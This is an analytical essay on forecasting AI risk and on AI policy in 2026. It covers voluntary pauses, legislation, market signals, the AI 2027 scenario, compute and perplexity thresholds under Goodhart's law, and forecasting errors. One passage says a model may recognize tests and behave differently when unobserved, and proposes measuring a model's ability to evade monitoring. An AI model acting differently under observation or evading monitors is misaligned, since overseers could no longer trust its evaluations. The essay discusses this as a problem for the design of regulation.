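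The companies reason that a careful developer who stops alone falls behind its competitors without making the world much safer. Anthropic proposed an international arrangement for slowing or pausing AI, and said that the leading labs would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But a set of such promises is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose that three companies each agree to hold back a dangerous model as long as the other two do, and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all three do is 51 percent, and once one breaks the agreement, the others are free to follow. A forecaster who relies on these frameworks therefore has to predict what the least careful company will do.

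Amodei argues that rivals also copy good behavior, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own account, and copying a practice that attracts staff is easier than copying a delay that costs revenue.

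Critics doubt that companies act on their own warnings when doing so is expensive. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reported in October that the company had been circulating a draft federal law weaker than one already before Congress. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed mandatory testing, government power to block dangerous models and a speed limit on AI research done by AI. The contrast might reflect a change of mind, a response to the criticism, or a difference between what the company wants and what it lobbies for.

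### Warnings that sped AI up

A warning about a danger can also increase it. Amodei writes that he worked on AI's risks as early as 2016 and came to believe that the size of those risks depended on who built the technology and how. That belief led him and others to leave OpenAI and found Anthropic in 2021. He writes that Anthropic influences other companies more when it leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

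Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might destroy humanity, had done more than anyone to accelerate the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it and helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding when few investors took the idea seriously. Altman was not a neutral judge, since he had reason to enjoy the irony. Some of Anthropic's early money also came from people worried about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who has funded research on the subject for years, led the company's first large investment round.

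It is much harder to say how far this sped up AI as a whole. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, and most would probably have kept building AI without Anthropic. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, investors had ample commercial reasons to fund AI even without warnings about its risks. The effect was probably greatest before then, when a little money and a few talented people made up a large share of the field. Nobody has measured the effect, and a proper estimate would have to subtract the safety research that the same warnings inspired.

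Warnings can also intensify a race between countries. Someone who hears that AI will be powerful enough to threaten humanity may conclude that it matters even more who has it first. Amodei himself argues against stopping partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first.

### Congress and the president

The US Congress has greatly changed what it is willing to discuss on AI, but it has passed no AI legislation. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

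*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with any Republican support, from a single backer.

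Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this slow pace to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. By his account, a rule that takes effect after 18 months would apply to a very different technology from the one lawmakers had in mind.

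The timing suggests that incidents influenced legislators more than forecasts did. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding safety standards. They based their case on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers, although forecasts of catastrophe had been available for years. Forecasts may still have helped people interpret the incidents. Someone who had never heard that AI might escape human control could have seen the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure.

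President Donald Trump's statements show how hard it is to tell whether a warning caused the reactions that followed it. Amodei published the first part of his essay on Saturday, September 12. On Monday Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). We can trace this reaction to a forecast more confidently than any of his others because he was answering it directly, and it went in the opposite direction from what Amodei wanted.

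Later that month Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On October 4, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On November 8 he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a softening. Less than two weeks later, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that he opposed stringent regulation (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

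The companies' warnings, OpenAI's September incidents and the midterm election are all possible causes of this shift. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Global Times (*涉AI，特朗普最新表态*, 2026) that the November statement came just after the election, while Americans were opposing data centers and calling for stronger regulation. Democrats had won control of Congress, and Trump said he was willing to work with them on safeguards.

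The administration's actions also went further than Trump's statements. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A forecaster who relied on Trump's speeches would have underestimated how much the government was already intervening.

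### What prices can reveal

Share prices may not show how investors forecast AI risk, even though investors have money at stake. ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because a slower expansion of AI could reduce demand for chips and for the materials used to build data centers. If that explanation is right, investors were reacting to the possibility that people would heed the warning, and the fall is little evidence of whether investors thought the warning was true.

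Share prices are especially poor evidence about the risk of extinction. An investor who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years can't profit from that belief by moving from shares into cash or bonds, because all three would be worthless if everyone died.

Interest rates might be more informative. In 2023 the researchers Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected AI to make them rich, or to kill them, would have less reason to save, so lenders would demand more. In the simplest version of the standard formula,

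real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + yearly growth in spending

If impatience is 1 percent and people expect 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone came to expect a 5 percent risk of extinction every year, the rate would be 8 percent, but it would also be 8 percent if they expected 7 percent growth and no risk. So low long-term rates are some evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse, but high rates don't show whether they expect a boom or a disaster. Heavy borrowing to build data centers can also raise rates, even if nobody expects either.

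The clearest reported case of a forecast moving the market came in February 2026. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI replaces so many office workers that spending collapses, unemployment passes 10 percent and American shares fall 38 percent by mid-2028. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, February 23, the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent, and many news reports blamed the scenario.

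Other news caused part of the market's fall. Over the weekend Trump had announced a higher tariff on imports, and IBM shares fell sharply that day after Anthropic said that Claude could help modernize old business software of the kind IBM maintains. Companies named in the scenario, including American Express and DoorDash, fell several times as much as the index, which is the best evidence that the scenario mattered. Even if it caused the index's whole 1 percent fall, a rise of less than three percentage points in investors' estimated probability of a 38 percent crash would explain that, since 3 percent of 38 is a little over 1. The fall may also have happened only because some investors expected others to sell.

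Optimistic forecasts can attract the investment that makes them come true. Suppose that AI companies' revenue in a given year equals $40 billion plus 60 cents for every dollar that investors had forecast, because investors who expect more revenue fund more computers and better products. A forecast of $100 billion is then exactly right. A forecast of $200 billion leads to revenue of $160 billion, so it is 25 percent too high, instead of the 100 percent it would have been if revenue had stayed at $100 billion. If investors use each year's result as the next forecast, revenue falls to $136 billion, then $122 billion, and continues toward $100 billion. If each dollar forecast added a dollar or more of revenue, revenue would not fall back.

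Spending on data centers counts as economic growth during construction, so a forecast that AI will raise growth can look correct for several years before anybody knows whether the finished data centers are worth what they cost.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, companies and countries keep racing, and an AI that nobody controls kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and people keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it toward a good future.

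Forecasts of AI risk have reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, and in October 2026 he became a member of the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). No public evidence connects his membership to his reading, and he would probably have become a member anyway. The government did little to slow AI in the year after the scenario came out.

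In early 2026 the scenario's forecasters graded its predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the less numerical predictions were on track. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three. Progress could also have slowed because people heeded the warning, but the pauses at OpenAI came only in July 2026 and later, so they can't explain the shortfall in 2025. The grades for 2025 therefore test the forecast itself, much as the first weeks of cases tested the Ebola model.

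Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers was late 2029, later than in the scenario. Three months afterward, the AI Futures Project, which he directs, reported that he had moved it earlier. Frequent revisions make it easier to see how the group responds to evidence, but the scenario's readers are more likely to remember the year in its title than the revised dates.

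According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, which proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group had moved from describing what would happen to recommending what should. Campaigners for a slowdown have reason to make the future without one look worse, and publishing grades and revisions helps outsiders check for this. Kokotajlo has also had to forecast the response to his own plan, and told a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication, that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

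### Counting on a response

A risk forecast that ignores how people will react will overstate the danger if they react sensibly. Amodei makes a similar point when he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. A forecaster who agrees should give a lower risk estimate than one who assumes that no one will change their behavior.

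But publishing the lower number, which already allows for a government reaction, can make that reaction less likely. Suppose the risk is 40 percent without strong safeguards and 5 percent with them, and a forecaster thinks governments have a 57 percent chance of imposing them. The overall risk is then about 20 percent. If officials read "20 percent", decide the problem is under control and become only 30 percent likely to act, the true risk rises to 29.5 percent. Reading "40 percent if you do nothing" would not give them the same reason to relax.

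The same disagreement occurs over existing safeguards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, wrote that regulation already sets "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on AI in high-stakes work such as medicine. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this and replies that one of the world's most influential websites had just released an untested AI update. Both may be right, because the caution that slows AI in hospitals may not slow it in fields without such regulation.

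So far the reactions have been modest. A forecaster who ignored them would have predicted the speed of AI progress almost as accurately, since Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only days and Congress has passed no law. Reactions may matter much more from now on, but judging by 2026, the strongest ones follow accidents. If AI's dangers arrive gradually, with smaller accidents before large ones, people will probably respond in time to prevent some of the harm, and forecasts that ignore this will be too pessimistic. Forecasts that assume such a response will be too optimistic if the first serious loss of control is irreversible, because no earlier accident will have prompted people to act.

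People who expect a response also disagree about how large it has to be. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland's group thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A forecast that "the world will respond" could therefore come true even if the response is far smaller than Lifland's group thinks necessary.

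## What happens when AI rules rely on a measured regularity?

Any law or agreement to slow AI down has to specify which models it covers. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model will be, so lawmakers choose something they can count and rely on its past connection with danger. This choice gives developers a reason to change the count.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This principle, now called Goodhart's law, is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On and off from 1973 to 1980, the Bank penalized British banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, hoping to restrain lending. Banks kept their deposits down by helping companies borrow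 directly from one another, which financed much of the same spending without adding to the deposits the Bank measured. When the Bank dropped the penalties in 1980, lending moved back onto the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped.

The Lucas critique applies to any relationship that depends on expectations about policy, including those nobody has made a target, such as the share of a raise that households spend. Goodhart's law can apply even when expectations don't change. The British banks wanted to lend as much as before and found a way to do it that the Bank of England didn't count.

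### Training compute

The usual measure for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and for years models trained with more of it were reliably more capable.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

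Compute predicts a model's ability only for a given level of know-how. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An American executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If the same pace has continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

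Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A small model trained on a larger one's answers gains much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, has also produced large gains from relatively few operations. California's threshold counts those operations, but they add little to the total. A model can also use more compute after release, by reasoning for longer or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best answer. None of these laws counts this extra compute toward its threshold.

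By early December 2026, the link between training compute and capability had weakened. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. But at the old rate of progress, developers would become ten times as efficient in a little over two years, and could then train the same models below the new threshold.

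The disclosure also affects plans to slow AI by monitoring large computing centers. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, assumes that developers can safely publish their algorithms because inspectors will watch every computing cluster big enough to use them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosed figure includes RL and other later training, and worried that unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build dangerous models. A commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

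### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

Economists look for this kind of avoidance by checking whether cases bunch just below a threshold. France, for example, has unusually many firms with 49 employees, because many of its labor rules begin at 50. A similar test for AI would need training compute figures for many models, which the leading companies keep secret.

The limited public evidence doesn't suggest that companies are deliberately avoiding the rule. Some Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ operations, whereas a company trying only to escape the rule would want to finish just under that threshold. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold, which it expects to affect its own models more than most rivals'. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It gave a commercial explanation, that OpenAI could get more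 from extra reinforcement learning than from a larger first stage of training.

The compute thresholds have weakened mostly because the technology changed, and Goodhart's law has played only a small part. It could matter more if the rules became more burdensome. Publishing a safety framework is easy for a large developer, but a threshold that triggered a long delay would give it a strong reason to train a model with slightly less compute.

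### Chips built to fit the rules

American limits on chip exports to China provide clearer evidence because the redesigned products are public. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept essentially the full processing speed of its best chips but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

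A year later the government dropped the data-exchange limit and based its rule on processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's performance scale, just under the 2,400 threshold. The H20 was much slower than the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, but read its memory faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. It relented that summer, and in January 2026 it began reviewing sales of considerably more powerful chips case by case.

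Each redesign is an example of Goodhart's law, because Nvidia met the measure while keeping as much as it could of what its customers wanted. Chinese buyers reacted to the rules they expected, as Lucas would have predicted. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. An analyst who projected Chinese demand from those orders would have made the same mistake as the governor with the tax-free weekend. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". If they believed her, designing to the limit became less profitable, even though the limit hadn't changed.

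Chinese developers also learned to do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing data exchange. This extra work makes most sense when the connections between chips are slow, so it looks like adaptation to the 2022 rule. V3 also saved compute by activating only a small part of the network for each word, but American developers with no chip shortage were already using that technique.

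A rough calculation suggests that much of DeepSeek V3's efficiency gain would have come anyway. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that V3, released 21 months later, took about a sixth as many. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it also falls to about a sixth in 21 months. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but by much less than the headlines suggested. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, although he competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls.

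The calculation can't show what Chinese companies would have achieved with unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls may therefore have slowed Chinese AI overall while pushing its engineers toward efficiency.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of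 the future*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct fragment a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower values are better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct fragment a 37 percent chance each time. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects the next jump in ability at 0.68 to 0.70.

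Measuring models by their loss fixes one fault of compute thresholds, since a more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. But nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and the relationship between the two has already been unsteady. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while their abilities grew enormously. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

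Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which come from OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

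| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objects that a company could raise its model's loss without making the model weaker. A developer could alter a model so that it always gives a 10 percent chance to a meaningless symbol. Every real word would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.70 would now score 0.805 and look weaker than the models that first solved open problems. The developer could later delete the symbol and get the original model back.

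An inspector would catch that trick easily, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes harder cases. A company might train its model to predict several fragments at once, divide words differently, or include data that spoils the score in a way that is hard to undo. It could have legitimate reasons for any of these, so inspectors might struggle to define cheating.

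Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward RL, which he considers possibly more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his evidence is that Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit would become a less accurate measure and would also change how companies build AI, perhaps for the worse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which limits its rivals accept, but Pachocki himself had listed the neglect of progress outside pretraining as a challenge.

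### How much would the limit slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how capability depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. He concluded that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. His plausible range for the remaining speed was 35 to 75 percent of the uncapped rate.

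The 52 percent figure is a reduced-form relationship, and Ivanov warns that it may not hold once a cap exists. Companies without a cap divide their researchers and computers between pretraining and everything else, but a capped company would move many of them to RL. If that raised the yearly gain outside pretraining by half, progress would run at about 10.4 points a year, or 78 percent of its old speed. But RL may yield less once the underlying pretrained model stops improving, and progress would then fall below 52 percent. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Data from companies that were free to do both pretraining and RL can't show which of these outcomes would occur under a cap.

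Under a cap, researchers would also keep finding better pretraining methods that they couldn't yet use. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, capability could rise quickly toward the old trend, much as Britain's money supply jumped when the Bank of England dropped its penalties. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because a temporary delay buys time and a first standard gives regulators something to amend. They would much prefer it if it also restricted pretraining research.

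### Designs that are harder to defeat

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently when it is not being tested, so even a rule based on direct tests of ability or safety can fail without deliberate cheating by the developer. Most proposals for more reliable rules therefore combine several measures with inspection.

Kaplan would add three measures to pretraining loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that shifted effort from pretraining to RL would then do worse on at least the first measure. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies, since outsiders can't test unreleased models. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal did not specify a first limit, an inspector or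 a penalty. Each company also currently measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test set. They also think auditors should read the training code and try to bring out any hidden ability.

The strongest case for inspection outside the official test comes from the car industry. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the laboratory emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The EU later added road tests, and new diesels became much cleaner in ordinary driving. An AI auditor has a harder job, because a road test measures the pollutant itself, and nobody can measure a model's danger as directly.

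A threshold also stays useful longer if officials can make exceptions to it. The European Commission may classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so staying just under the line doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid this. A developer above the line may argue that its model is safe. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting in 2027. Lucas would have recognized the drawback of this discretion, because companies find it harder to plan around rules they can't predict.

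Even good measurements can change once a rule depends on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, and it expects the figures to shift if the industry agrees to slow down. The current numbers are therefore a poor guide to what a limit based on them would achieve.

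Waiting periods like Anthropic's 14 days depend less on measured regularities. An inspector only needs to know when a model finished training and whether researchers are using it, not how capable it is. A company could still try to avoid the wait by updating one model continuously, so that no version counted as new.

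## Which AI trends depended on limits that have since been lifted?

When a quantity grows steadily, a constraint is often holding it to that rate. Growth speeds up if the constraint is lifted and slows if a tighter one takes effect. Past data show the growth rate under the old constraint, but usually not what the constraint was.

Suppose the computing power used to train the largest AI models grows fourfold every year, roughly as it did for more than a decade. A forecast that extends this trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale combines two sources of growth. Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, and companies spend about 2.9 times as many dollars (1.4 × 2.9 is about 4).

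Spending can't keep nearly tripling every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $20 billion in five years, $500 billion in eight, and more than the United States now produces in a year in twelve. When companies reach the most they are willing to pay, growth in computing power would fall to 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold over three years instead of 64-fold. An analyst who tracked only total computing power would see no sign of the slowdown beforehand, but one who tracked prices and spending separately could estimate roughly when it would come.

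### Population and income before and after 1800

For centuries before 1800, land limited how much food England could produce. When the population grew, more workers shared the same land and wages fell. When plague killed a third or more of the population in the fourteenth century, wages rose, and a century later a laborer's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Wages fell again as the population recovered. Better farming mostly led to more people, who were about as poor as their ancestors.

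In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus explained why wages fell when population grew, and five hundred years of English data supported him. England's population then grew from more than 8 million in 1801 to about 30 million in 1901. By the old relationship, wages should have collapsed, but they roughly doubled. Coal, machines and imported food made production less dependent on English land, and families later chose to have fewer children. Since 1800 the world's population has grown about eightfold and average income more than tenfold.

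The relationship Malthus described between population and living standards fit the past well and had held through wars, plagues and changes of government. It failed because a limit present in all the earlier data stopped applying. Understanding that limit would not have been enough to predict this, and historians still disagree about why sustained growth began when and where it did.

### How forecasts of AI fared

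*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months.

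| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
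| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in late 2024) | September 2026 |

Some of these misses trace back to a limit that developers lifted in late 2024. Until then, language models learned mostly by predicting human-written text and answered almost immediately. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they learn partly through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

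Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents the best evidence that this changed the trend. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three measures, the best fit was one line for older models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models got only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not directed much reinforcement learning at such conditions.

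Lifting a limit should produce this pattern, with faster progress where the new method works and the old pace elsewhere. But developers made several changes within the same few months, including letting models use more computing power to answer, so Epoch AI couldn't tell which one mattered most. The fourth measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

Most of the forecasts that Todd scored came after this change. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

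Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, show how far off such a compromise can be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days since 2023 (METR 2026). From a horizon of one hour, the slower rate gives about 13 hours after two years and the faster rate about 48. The compromise gives about 25 hours, which is off by a factor of nearly two whichever trend is right.

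The people in Leeper and Zha's model faced the same problem when they tried to infer the central bank's regime from a few months of money growth. A value between two regimes can be a sensible estimate of their average, but it describes neither regime.

FrontierMath is a clearer case of underestimation. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. Models solved about 2 percent when the test came out in November 2024 and 40 percent at the end of 2025, so the odds improved about 33-fold in 13 months. At that rate, models would have solved almost 90 percent by September 2026, close to the actual 94 percent. No further limit had to be lifted in 2026 to produce that score.

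Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. That gap turned out not to hold AI back. The revenue forecasts are harder to classify, because better models attract customers but revenue was already growing quickly.

Most of the misses in the table could follow from the same mistake, which was to expect the acceleration of late 2024 to fade, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are always too cautious about AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Even the best of the aggressive forecasts, *AI 2027*, was too fast, since Todd puts actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of its predicted pace.

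### Do human researchers still set the pace?

Until recently, people came up with nearly all the ideas in AI research, wrote the code and interpreted the results. If progress was limited mainly by their time, AI that does their work could remove that limit, and past progress would be a poor guide to the future. But if progress was limited mainly by computing power for experiments, extra labor would help much less.

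Faster coding alone has a limited effect on research output. Suppose a researcher's 16-day project is half coding and half other work. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes nine days, eight for the other work and one for the code. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that researchers' total output must have risen much less if work other than coding holds them back, though some of his colleagues disagree. If that other work took half of researchers' time and they couldn't do less of it per project, useful code could at most have doubled. The eightfold increase would then mean that staff now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

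Experiments can measure the speed-up on a single task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain between model generations, but the study was a pilot, its task had a clear target that a computer could measure, and nobody had to decide whether the program was worth speeding up.

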